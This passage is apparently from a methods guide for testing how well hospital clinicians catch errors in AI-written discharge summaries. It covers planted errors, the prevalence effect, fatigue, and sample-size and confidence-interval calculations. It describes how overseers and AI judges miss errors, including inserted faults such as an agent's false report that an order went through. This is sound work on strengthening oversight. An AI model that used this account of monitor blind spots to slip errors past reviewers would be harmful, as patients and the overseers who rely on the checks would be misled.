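An overseer can fail at the first step by signing a draft unread, or by reading it and seeing no reason to open the chart. Software that highlights passages it is unsure about may encourage this, because overseers may assume that everything else is safe. *MDEF-AI* describes a similar tendency, "AI omission trust", in which clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. An overseer who doesn't check the draft against the chart can let through any error in it, including a fatal overdose.

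Evidence is independent if it does not come from the AI system's own output. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study that used simulated patient records, shows why independent evidence matters. One AI summary referred to a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication because the disease was getting worse. This is a common reason for increasing a dose, so nothing in the sentence looks wrong. But a clinician who reviewed the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done. Possible use errors at this step include relying on memory, opening another patient's chart and asking the AI system to confirm its own draft. A doctor might also check the draft against a ward note that an AI scribe wrote. If the summary took the wrong dose from that note, the two will match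 and the patient will still get the overdose.

Which errors overseers find depends partly on whether they start from the draft or the chart. A doctor who goes through the draft line by line and looks up each item in the chart can find a wrong dose, but will not find an allergy that the draft leaves out. To find omissions, the doctor has to start from the chart and look for each important item in the draft. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. Omissions may be more common than these comments suggest, because physicians could report only the ones they noticed.

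An overseer may also see a difference and underestimate its importance. One of the summaries in that study described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate". Someone in a hurry could take that for a wording choice, but it could lead another doctor to treat the patient inappropriately. Overestimating a difference causes problems too. A nurse who holds up a summary over a misspelt street name keeps a patient waiting and takes up a doctor's time, and the doctor may be slower to respond when the nurse next calls.

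Finally, the overseer has to act. They may correct the dose in the drug list but leave it wrong in the paragraph below, save the wrong version, as the reviewer in London did, or change a dose that was right. A nurse may comment on a wrong dose and release the summary before any doctor has read it. People may also be reluctant to make some corrections. In the workshops by Faas and colleagues, one participant looked for answers that had been given too many points and felt bad about taking points away from students, while another in the same group tried to rescue students whom the system had wrongly failed and had a more positive experience. Nurses might similarly hesitate to report a problem that will keep a patient in hospital for another three hours.

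### Choosing the critical tasks

Some steps in using a medical device are usually more dangerous than others, but in oversight the danger depends mostly on the error in the draft. All five steps are critical if the draft contains a tenfold overdose, and none is if its only fault is a clumsy sentence. The hospital should therefore list the kinds of error its AI system might make, judge how much harm each could do, and treat catching the dangerous ones as its critical tasks.

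The hospital can take a first list of errors from *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the plan for a study of AI-written discharge documents for patients. The treating physician in that study records errors in seven categories, including factual errors such as wrong doses or allergies, omissions such as missing follow-up appointments, content that the source documents do not support, unclear language, and contradictions between sections. The hospital can then add errors its staff have already found.

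To judge severity, the hospital could borrow a method from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for two months and evaluated 356 of its notes. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by how much it could harm the patient if nobody corrected it. The hospital might ask several experienced clinicians to rate each kind of error separately and count an average of 4 or more as serious. As in device testing, the raters should ignore how often they expect the error to occur.

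The resulting table might include these rows:

| What the overseer has to do | Possible use error | Possible harm | Severity | Critical task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each dose against the drug chart | Leaves a tenfold overdose, or changes a correct dose | Poisoning, or a disease left untreated | Serious | Yes |
| Check that all drug allergies are in the draft | Checks only what the draft contains | A severe reaction to a drug that another doctor prescribes | Serious | Yes |
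| Check that the draft lists test results still to come | Misses that a biopsy result is outstanding | Late treatment of a cancer | Serious | Yes |
| Keep a summary back until someone has corrected a dangerous error | Reports the error but releases the summary | The same harm as if nobody had noticed | Serious | Yes |
| Improve unclear wording | Leaves a clumsy but accurate sentence | The next doctor has to read it twice | Minor | No |

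The fourth row matters most for nurses, who can't correct a dose themselves. If the test ended when the nurse pointed out the error, it would count as a success even if the patient went home with the wrong dose. The hospital should therefore define success as a summary that is correct, or still on hold, at the end of the session. Overseers of AI agents have other critical tasks, such as stopping an action before it takes effect.

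The hospital should expect to revise the table. The FDA describes a device maker's list of critical tasks as dynamic, because the maker learns more about how people use the product as the design develops. For instance, if a formative test showed that doctors correct doses in the drug list but never look at the patient instructions, which repeat those doses, the hospital would add a row for checking the instructions.

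The table may also help with the shortage of time, because doctors who stop polishing sentences and spend all four minutes on the critical tasks may be able to finish them. The hospital can find out by timing a few doctors as they make these checks carefully. If they still need six minutes, the hospital has to find more time or send them fewer drafts before a validation test is worth running.

### Simulating time pressure, fatigue and long runs of correct drafts

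Test participants may be unrealistically careful, which the FDA warns can lead a maker to underestimate problems in formative tests. Overseers have even more reason to be careful because they know that the hospital is interested in errors. Realistic working conditions can reduce some of this extra care. Misses also seem most likely under these conditions because, according to *MDEF-AI*, automation bias is most pronounced under time pressure and when the system has been highly accurate in the past.

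Time pressure is the easiest of the three to reproduce. The hospital can give each doctor eight drafts and 32 minutes to divide among them. A countdown for each draft would be less realistic, because doctors normally decide for themselves which drafts deserve a longer look. Participants who have to stay for the full 32 minutes have no reason to hurry and can check everything, so the hospital could let them leave when they finish or have another task waiting. The graders in the workshops had too little time to check every answer. The time limit in the test should match the one on the ward, because a doctor with 15 seconds per draft would be doing a different job from one with four minutes.

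Interruptions should also resemble those on the ward. A facilitator can phone the participant at a preset point with a routine question about another patient. Some of these calls should come when the participant has begun to correct an error. The London reviewer lost concentration at that stage, and a test without interruptions would probably have recorded the error as caught.

Evidence on fatigue is mixed. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether news items were fake, and their accuracy fell from 71.2% on the first ten items to 60.9% on items 21 to 30. However, this finding was exploratory, and the analysis did not account for people who dropped out. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no sign of fatigue when judges compared pairs of texts and chose the one they thought a human had written. The share choosing one type of text stayed at about 46% in the early, middle and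 late parts of a session. But the judges' choices were close to an even split from the start, which left little room for fatigue to make them worse.

Neither study shows how a doctor performs after ten hours on a ward. The hospital can run some sessions at the start of a shift and others at the end, using equally difficult drafts, rather than trying to tire people out in a test room. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking how often overseers accept or override outputs as they become tired. If the hospital's logs show that doctors change far fewer drafts after 6 p.m., it should schedule some sessions then. That drop alone would not prove that fatigue was the cause, since the evening's patients may have had shorter stays and easier summaries.

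The same paper recommends rotating people between tasks and sharing long periods of oversight between several people. If the hospital plans to do this, it should introduce the new rota before the validation test, so that the test reflects the conditions overseers will work under.

Long runs of correct drafts are much harder to simulate. A doctor who checks eight drafts a day sees a dangerous error about once every six working days. The probability that the next 100 drafts contain no dangerous error is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and checking them takes the doctor two and a half working weeks. No test session can last that long. A session of eight drafts with the real error rate would usually contain no dangerous error, so the hospital has to plant errors more often than they normally occur.

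Habits can change over even longer periods. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied 207 days of reviews in which 400 people checked code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second half. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, it rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.8% in the last. The increase was gradual, and the reviewers' comments became no less varied or specific on four standard measures, so a manager who read the comments might not have noticed any change.

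This looks like growing complacency, but the AI agents may have written better code as the months went by, and the study did not check which approvals were mistakes. If overseers do become less careful over months, starting a session with 20 correct drafts will reproduce little of the effect.

A better approach is to test doctors who have already used the AI system for several months, because they bring their habits to the test. If the system is new, the hospital can run a pilot first, with a second person checking every summary to protect patients while the doctors get used to the system. The doctors should not know about the second check, or they may rely on it. The test session should begin with correct drafts, and the number before the first planted error should vary between participants so that they can't warn each other which draft contains it.

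Formative tests can vary one working condition at a time to show which ones matter. The hospital should not combine the worst conditions in every session, because if a doctor misses a wrong dose at the end of a night shift, with the phone ringing and half the usual time, nobody can tell which condition to change. In the validation test, most sessions should reflect an ordinary day, and some should reproduce bad conditions that really occur, such as a winter evening when two of the 12 doctors are off sick and the other ten have to check all 96 drafts.

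## Building the set of AI errors for the test

The hospital now knows which errors its overseers have to catch. To test whether they catch them, it needs draft summaries that contain such errors, and it has to know where each one is. The hospital could get nearly any catch rate it wanted through its choice of errors, because almost any doctor would notice a dose a thousand times too high, but almost none would notice a wrong dose that also appears in the chart.

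### Collected, written and inserted errors

The most realistic errors are those the AI system has already made. The hospital probably has a log of corrections and complaints, but it contains only errors that somebody noticed. A test built from it would leave out the errors doctors are worst at catching and so overstate the catch rate. Instead, the hospital can draw drafts at random and have clinicians compare each one with the full chart. If 2% of drafts contain a dangerous error, finding 20 would mean checking about 1,000 drafts, which takes 100 hours at six minutes each. The vendor may also replace the model before the test takes place.

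Experts can write errors instead. An experienced pharmacist knows which mix-ups kill patients and can write one that the system hasn't made yet. But the pharmacist's experience is mostly of human mistakes, so they might not think to include a drug that nobody prescribed, as AI scribes sometimes do.

The easiest method is to have a program alter correct drafts, for example by moving a decimal point. The program can produce hundreds of errors and record the position of each. However, it makes only the kinds of error its programmer thought of, in the proportions the programmer chose, and some of the altered passages will read oddly.

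*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on both inserted and real errors in published AI papers. The checker found 60% of the 90 inserted errors. Calculating the same rate for real errors would have required knowing how many the papers contained. To measure how often the checker's objections were correct, human researchers examined 316 passages it had flagged in unaltered papers and confirmed 263 as real errors. The hospital can likewise use inserted errors to measure its overseers' catch rate, and their objections to correct drafts to measure false alarms.

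Combining the three methods probably suits the hospital best. The hospital can use a random sample to learn what kinds of error the system makes, have a pharmacist add dangerous errors that the sample missed, insert these errors into correct drafts, and have a clinician edit each draft until it reads naturally.

### An example of controlled insertion

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) shows how to insert errors carefully. The study tested AI judges, which are language models that check another AI system's work. The hospital can copy much of the method. However, the study included no human overseers, so its detection rates don't show how well doctors would do.

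Ghafouri had AI agents do tasks in a simulated health record system, such as looking up a blood result and ordering a drug. Ghafouri kept only the runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and used a script to write more where the agents had produced too few correct runs. Ghafouri then copied correct runs and inserted exactly one error into each copy. The 416 faulty copies covered eight kinds of error, including the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a skipped laboratory check and a false report that an order had gone through. Ghafouri used fixed rules to grade each error's severity, but no clinician reviewed the grades.

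Each judge then assessed the faulty copies and the correct originals separately. The main measure was

Δ = (share of faulty copies flagged) − (share of correct originals flagged).

This difference is zero for a judge that objects to everything. When the judges saw only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones, so Δ was close to zero. When they saw the whole run, including what the record system had returned, Δ rose to 0.75.

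If a wrong dose also appeared in the agent's final answer, Ghafouri changed it there too, because a contradiction would have revealed the error. The study also included 60 harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an extra zero after a decimal, to check that judges weren't just reacting to signs of editing. In the hospital's test, the clinician who inserts the errors should also reword a few sentences in the correct drafts.

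The mix of errors was less realistic. Ghafouri inserted most kinds 60 times each, but real errors cluster in certain kinds. Among 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted, the rule-based checker flagged nine, all for the same fault. In each, the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified this. The average catch rate for inserted errors can therefore differ a lot from the average for real ones. The hospital should calculate a catch rate for each kind of error. If it also wants an overall rate, it should weight each kind's rate by how often that kind occurred in its random sample.

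### Omissions, plausible values and silent errors

A doctor can find an omission only by going back to the chart. Similarly, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a lawyer can find a precedent missing from an AI-drafted document only by redoing the research. Omissions are also hard to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from notes of medical consultations to test AI judges. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the checks. The rest failed mostly because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. At the hospital, deleting "penicillin" from the allergy line isn't enough if a later paragraph mentions the rash that penicillin caused. A draft with such a trace may still be worth including, because the next doctor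 might read only the allergy line, but the hospital should label it as a partial omission.

The AI judges were much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content, but this may not be true of people. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and objective errors. The hospital needs enough errors of each kind in the test to find out how its own overseers compare.

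Some of the wrong values should look normal. A doctor might spot a tenfold overdose of a familiar drug without opening the chart. But if the draft says 10 mg where the chart says 5 mg, the doctor will catch the error only by comparing the two. The higher dose may be ordinary for most patients but dangerous for one with failing kidneys. In Ghafouri's study, the AI judges had the most trouble with reported values that contradicted the record.

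The set also needs silent errors, which no warning or failed check reveals. If the hospital's software warns the doctor about an overdose and the doctor catches it, that shows the doctor responded to the warning, but it is little evidence of whether they would have found the error alone. The hospital should run every faulty draft through its usual software and separately count the errors that trigger a warning. The skipped laboratory checks in Ghafouri's study were silent to the benchmark's grader, which accepted all 38 because the final order was unchanged.

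### Establishing the right answer

The best evidence that a draft is wrong is a record made independently of the AI system, such as a drug chart or a laboratory report. A summary that a doctor wrote or signed is weaker evidence. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Their standard was strict, since a good note can leave out some of what the patient said. Even so, a hospital that used such notes as its answer key would mark some overseers' correct answers as wrong.

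The correct drafts need checking as thoroughly as the faulty ones. If 2% of the system's drafts contain a dangerous error and the hospital took 36 straight from the system, assuming they were correct, the chance that at least one contained such an error would be 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. A doctor who found that error would be scored as raising a false alarm.

Two or more clinicians should compare each draft with the chart, working separately and without knowing where the planted errors are. The hospital should then use the record to settle every discrepancy that any of them reports, rather than take a majority vote, because a majority can miss an error that one expert notices. If three experts each have an independent 40% chance of noticing a particular omission, the chance that at least two notice it is only 35%, but the chance that at least one does is 78%. Epping, Caplin and colleagues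 (2026) saw this problem in practice in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, where students classified pictures of blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes among seven judgments appeared to miss even more.

The experts may agree that a draft is wrong but disagree about how serious the error is. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same details, their agreement was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models given a written guide to the grades reached 0.66. The researchers used the lower grade where the models still disagreed. An independent clinician who applied the guide to 12 findings matched the existing grade on nine and was one grade away on the other three.

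Before the test, the hospital could adopt a similar rule that an error counts as critical only if both experts grade it as serious. If they disagree about whether the draft is wrong at all, a third expert decides from the record. If the third expert can't tell from the record, the hospital leaves the item out of the catch rate. This rule makes the test somewhat easier than real work because it removes borderline cases that doctors also face. The hospital can keep a few borderline cases in the test and report separately what overseers did with them.

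### Unfairness and errors beyond the overseer's knowledge

Some outputs have no agreed right answer. Suppose the AI system writes fuller advice about pain relief for men than for women after the same operation. Each draft might be acceptable on its own, so a nurse who sees only one cannot detect the problem. The hospital could make pairs of charts that differ only in the patient's sex and give a nurse the drafts for both, with several other drafts in between. Even then, experts might disagree about whether a difference was justified.

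If hospital policy entitles every patient to the same advice after this operation, the hospital can score a draft without it as an ordinary omission. If no such policy exists, the hospital can report the share of overseers who refer the case to someone responsible for fairness, alongside the experts' divided opinions. It shouldn't count these cases in the catch rate. It also shouldn't rely on individual overseers to find unfair patterns, which an analyst can look for by comparing thousands of drafts.

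Other errors are impossible for any overseer to catch. Ghafouri states formally that if an error changes nothing the judge can see, the expected value of Δ is zero. For example, when the chart itself contains the wrong dose, even the most careful doctor will approve a draft that matches it. Planting such errors would lower the catch rate without testing the overseers, so the hospital should instead list them as a risk that needs another safeguard.

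The case is different when the overseer has the evidence but lacks the knowledge to interpret it. A discharge nurse may see two unusual drugs in both the draft and the chart without knowing that the AI system has left out an essential warning about taking them together. The hospital should include such drafts if nurses receive them in practice, because these misses also harm patients. It should note in advance what knowledge nurses need to catch each error. If nurses miss most of these errors, the hospital could send such drafts to a pharmacist.

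### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005 by having participants search for targets in computer displays somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that people stopped searching sooner after seeing many displays without a target.

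Fleck and Mitroff challenged this explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They asked 20 people to find a tool among toys, clothes and other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a target | Misses without corrections | Misses with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

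Many participants evidently noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key out of habit. But they spent less than three seconds on each display on average, whereas a doctor has four minutes for each draft, so hasty keypresses probably explain few of the doctor's misses.

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Including the added cases, about 1% of the patients in that workload had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers the group had missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six. The setting and the prevalence both changed, so the study can't separate their effects, but the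 hospital's test will also differ from the ward in both respects.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made people much less willing to report a target but did not consistently reduce their ability to tell targets from other items. This shift in threshold is partly reasonable. The odds that a draft is safe are 9 to 1 at a prevalence of 10% and 49 to 1 at 2%, so at 2% a doctor needs evidence of an error about five times as strong for the draft to be as likely to be wrong as at 10%. The shift was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices, and it was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be somewhat too high.

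Some experiments have found no effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Most of this research also used pictures, so the size of the effect is uncertain when people check text against a chart.

How often each kind of error appears may matter, as well as the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of an airport security game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A doctor who often sees wrong doses but almost never sees a missing allergy may therefore catch wrong doses far more reliably.

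Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Earlier research had found that correct marks helped people and wrong marks made them perform worse. In Kunar's experiment, people missed fewer cancers if they searched the image themselves before seeing the marks, with no increase in false alarms. A doctor who reads the AI draft before the chart works in the less favourable order, but the test has to keep that order if it is normal practice on the ward.

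Prevalence also affects whether checking is worth the time. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs that another AI system had drafted. Its instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and an undetected error as 600 minutes, so checking everything was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% (27/600) of the briefs were wrong. When the researchers told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, though not exactly as their theory predicted. The reviewer was an AI model, and doctors don't make this calculation, but a doctor facing the same tradeoff would have good reason to check every draft at a prevalence of 10% and to skip many at 2%.

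Attempts to reduce the effect have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and these also caused more false alarms.

### What participants know about the test

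The wording of the instructions can add to the extra care people take in a test. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) gave two groups the same search task, with opening instructions that differed only in how many targets to expect. This difference had a major effect on how people searched. If the hospital asked doctors to find the mistakes in 40 drafts, it would be measuring how well they hunt for errors. It should instead give them the instruction they have on the ward, to check the summaries and sign those that are ready to send.

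The hospital doesn't have to lie to participants. The consent form can say that the session examines how well the review process works, that some drafts may contain deliberate errors, and that the hospital will reveal their number and position only afterwards. The hospital should not claim that all the drafts are genuine or that the session is testing the software's speed. Evans and colleagues obtained ethics approval and their radiologists' written consent before adding any cases, and none of the participants reported recognising an added case in the clinic.

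Because the participants are employees, someone other than their manager should invite them, and the hospital should promise not to use individual results for discipline. It should show each participant which errors they missed, but only after everyone has finished, so that nobody can pass the answers on. Feedback during the test would also be unrealistic, since doctors seldom learn on the ward that they have missed something.

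This openness will probably make participants more careful than usual, and realistic working conditions can only partly make up for that.

### The hospital's test set

Each overseer checks 40 summaries, four of which contain a planted critical error. Doctors do this in five 32-minute sessions of eight summaries each, spread over several shifts. Some sessions contain no planted error and others contain two, so a doctor who has found one can't assume the remaining summaries are safe. The nurses have a separate set based on their own patients.

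Each doctor receives one error of each of these kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Evidence for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | A heart drug at 50 mg a day instead of 5 mg | Drug chart |
| Missing allergy | No mention of a severe reaction to penicillin | Allergy record |
| Missing follow-up | No mention of a biopsy result still to come | Laboratory system |
| False addition | A blood thinner that nobody prescribed | Drug chart |

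The hospital starts with 40 drafts that its experts have confirmed as correct. It makes faulty copies of 12 of them, three for each kind of error. Every doctor gets four of the faulty copies, the correct versions of the other eight, and the 28 drafts that have no faulty copy. Each faulty copy goes to a third of the doctors. The hospital can then compare how often doctors object to the same draft with and without the error. This also makes tips from colleagues less useful, because a doctor who hears about a wrong dose may well have the correct version. A few of the correct drafts should contain something surprising but right, such as an unusually high dose that the chart supports, to test whether doctors reject anything that looks odd.

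Four errors in 40 drafts is a prevalence of 10%, five times the 2% that overseers meet in practice, so the test may inflate the catch rate. Fleck and Mitroff tested both rates. When participants couldn't correct their answers, they caught 81% of targets at 10% prevalence and 69% at 2%. When they could, they caught 90% at both. These figures come from a quick picture search, so the hospital can't use them to adjust its own result.

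At the real prevalence, a doctor would need to check 200 drafts to meet four errors, which would take more than 13 hours. Testing 15 doctors would then take 200 hours rather than 40. If each doctor still checked only 40 drafts, the whole group would meet about 12 errors instead of 60, too few to learn much about any one kind of error.

A less time-consuming compromise is to have five additional doctors review 200 drafts each over several weeks, which would take about 67 hours in total. The drafts would include 20 errors in all, enough to reveal a large drop in the catch rate but not a small one. The hospital could also plant occasional errors in live work, with safeguards to stop them reaching patients. If it does neither, it should treat the test result as a probable upper limit on the share of errors its doctors catch on the ward.

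Dangerous drafts are rarer on the ward than in the test, so a smaller share of doctors' objections will be correct there, even if the doctors behave the same way. If they catch 75% of dangerous drafts and wrongly object to 5% of safe ones, about 63% of their objections are correct in a test where one draft in ten is dangerous, but only about 23% are correct on a ward where one in 50 is. The hospital therefore can't use the share of correct objections in the test to predict how much time its doctors will spend on false alarms.

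## Setting acceptance criteria and sample sizes

The hospital has to decide what result would be good enough before it runs its test. If it waits until afterwards, someone will find a reason to accept almost any catch rate. Langer and colleagues (2025) warn that, without concrete standards, virtually any oversight arrangement could count as compliant. In hindsight, an organisation can defend whatever it did as the best possible option.

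The medical method helps less here than elsewhere, because the FDA asks device makers to find and correct flaws but sets no pass mark. A hospital that relies on overseers to stop dangerous errors usually also needs to know how many they stop.

### Correcting flaws and measuring a rate

The FDA's reasons for not setting a numerical pass mark also apply to tests of human overseers. If a review screen hides the patient's allergies behind a tab, the hospital should change it whether 3% or 8% of doctors miss an allergy as a result. The catch rate also depends heavily on which errors the hospital plants, and a pass mark gives managers an excuse to stop looking for the causes of missed errors once doctors meet it.

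But a redesign can't prevent some misses. A doctor with a clear screen and enough time will still overlook a wrong dose now and then. If the hospital knows only that it has corrected every flaw it found, it can't tell whether 20 dangerous errors a year get past its overseers or 400. It needs to know which to decide whether to use the AI system at all.

The FDA uses numerical criteria for a related kind of study. Companies that sell nonprescription drugs sometimes have to show that ordinary shoppers understand the label. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends that the company set a target in advance for each main message, such as when to stop taking the drug, and base it on the message's clinical significance. The study succeeds only if the whole 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95%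 of studies) lies above the target. If the target is 90% and a small study finds that 92% of people understood, the study has probably failed, because the true rate could easily be 85%.

The FDA also wants participants' answers in their own words, since these sometimes contradict the numbers. A participant asked whether a person with diabetes may take a drug has a 50% chance of guessing right, so the interviewer also asks why. The hospital has a similar problem when a doctor rejects a draft for its clumsy style without noticing the wrong dose in it.

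The hospital can combine the two approaches, as participants in a seminar on AI oversight suggested (Langer, 2026). Its acceptance criteria would then be that overseers reach a fixed catch rate and that no dangerous miss has a cause the hospital could practicably correct. If overseers reach the catch rate but miss one dangerous error because the allergy tab was hidden, the hospital still has to fix the tab. If the hospital has corrected everything it can and the catch rate is still too low, it can't rely on its overseers.

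### What 15 people can show

Suppose 15 doctors each review one draft with a wrong dose. The chance of seeing at least one miss is 79% if doctors miss one wrong dose in ten, and 54% if they miss one in 20. The chances are the same for use errors that occur at those rates in a device test with 15 users.

If all 15 catch the dose, the same arithmetic shows how bad they could be despite the perfect score. With an independent probability p that each doctor misses the dose, the hospital looks for the miss rate at which 15 catches in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

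(1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.18.

The perfect score therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above 18%. At a miss rate of 18%, 180 of the hospital's 1,000 dangerous errors would get through each year. If a larger test has no misses, this upper limit is about 3/n, where n is the number of trials, so 100 trials would rule out miss rates above about 3%.

### The hospital's criterion

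The hospital decides that it can tolerate at most 50 dangerous errors a year getting past its overseers. With N dangerous errors a year and a tolerance of T, the required catch rate is

1 − T/N = 1 − 50/1,000 = 95%.

The figure of 50 is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, and it can't be calculated from a formula. The hospital might base it on how many dangerous errors its summaries contained when doctors wrote them by hand.

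The figure of 1,000 dangerous errors a year is also an estimate. If the hospital based it on finding 20 dangerous errors in 1,000 randomly chosen drafts, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. That is between 650 and 1,530 errors a year, which would require a catch rate of 92% to 97%. The hospital keeps 95% as its target but should recalculate it whenever it has a better estimate of the error rate.

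To show that overseers catch more than 95% of errors, the hospital needs a result that would be unlikely if they caught only 95%. With no misses in n trials, this requires

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4,

which rounds up to 59 trials. If the hospital allows up to m misses, it adds up the probabilities of getting 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m misses, and looks for the smallest n that satisfies

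Σ C(n, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05, for k from 0 to m,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials are misses.

| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true catch rate is 98% | Chance of passing if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |
| 6 | 234 | 81% | 99% |

The 59-trial plan is the smallest, but overseers who catch 98% of errors, which is more than the hospital requires, would fail it 70% of the time. For label studies, the FDA recommends a sample large enough that a product good enough to pass has an 80% to 90% chance of doing so. By that standard, the hospital needs 234 trials if it expects a catch rate of 98%. The agency's rule for confidence intervals is also stricter than the table's. It allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing instead of 5%, which raises the smallest plan from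 59 trials to 72.

The hospital has to choose one of these plans before the test and keep to it. If it ran the test three times and reported the best result, overseers with a catch rate of exactly 95% would have up to a 14% chance of passing at least once.

### The result, and why 120 trials count as 75

Fifteen doctors and 15 nurses take the test. Each reviews 40 summaries, four of which contain one planted error, for a total of 120 planted errors and 1,080 correct summaries. The overseers catch 108 of the errors, a catch rate of 90%, and raise false alarms on 54 of the correct summaries, a false alarm rate of 5%.

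The formulas above assume that all trials are independent, but each overseer completed four trials. A doctor who never opens the drug chart may miss several errors for that same reason, so the second miss adds less information than the first. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which repeated trials increase the variance of an average.

If p is the catch rate, a single trial scored 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss has variance p(1 − p). Suppose any two trials by the same person have correlation ρ. The total score from m trials then has variance

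m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first term is what independent trials would give, and the second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of trials by the same person. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With four trials each and an assumed correlation of 0.2, it is

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6,

and the 120 trials carry about as much information as 120/1.6 = 75 independent ones. For a proportion p from n independent trials, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives the 95% confidence interval as

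[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n).

With p = 0.9 and n = 75, the interval runs from about 81% to 95%. The hospital needed the whole interval to lie above 95%, so its overseers have not met the criterion. At these rates, they would miss between about 50 and 190 dangerous errors a year. The true number may well be higher, because errors are rarer on the ward than in the test and so easier to miss.

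The hospital can check the assumed correlation of 0.2 against the results. If misses were independent, about 20 of the 30 overseers would have caught all four errors (30 × 0.9⁴). If instead 24 caught all four and the other six missed two each, the correlation would be about 0.26. That estimate is rough because there are so few misses, but the result would show that some overseers miss many more errors than others.

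### Lessons from radiology

Radiology researchers have long dealt with this problem. To find out whether software helps radiologists spot tumours, they often run a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several radiologists read the same set of images with and without the software. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives recommendations for testing such software, and part of an appendix covers sources of bias in studies that use existing images. Ulrich's *Clinical Performance Assessments* stresses that these studies must account for differences between readers and inconsistency in the same reader.

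They are a better statistical model for the hospital than a device validation test because they treat both the readers and the cases as samples. Another 30 overseers would have got somewhat different results, and so would another set of planted errors. Roughly, the variance of the measured catch rate is

(variance between readers / number of readers) + (variance between cases / number of cases) + (remaining variance / number of trials).

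Adding cases does nothing to the first term. A within-person correlation of 0.2 means that overseers' true catch rates vary with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If the hospital tested only five doctors, this alone would leave an uncertainty of about 12 points either way, even if each of them reviewed thousands of drafts. With 30 overseers it is about 5 points. (If a group is so small that the hospital can test every member, this uncertainty disappears until somebody leaves.)

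The hospital's test is also short of cases. The doctors' 60 trials used only 12 faulty drafts, each of which five doctors saw, and the nurses' set worked the same way. If one wrong dose was unusually hard to spot, several people probably missed it. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 between trials on the same draft, the design effect rises from 1.6 to

1 + 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.0,

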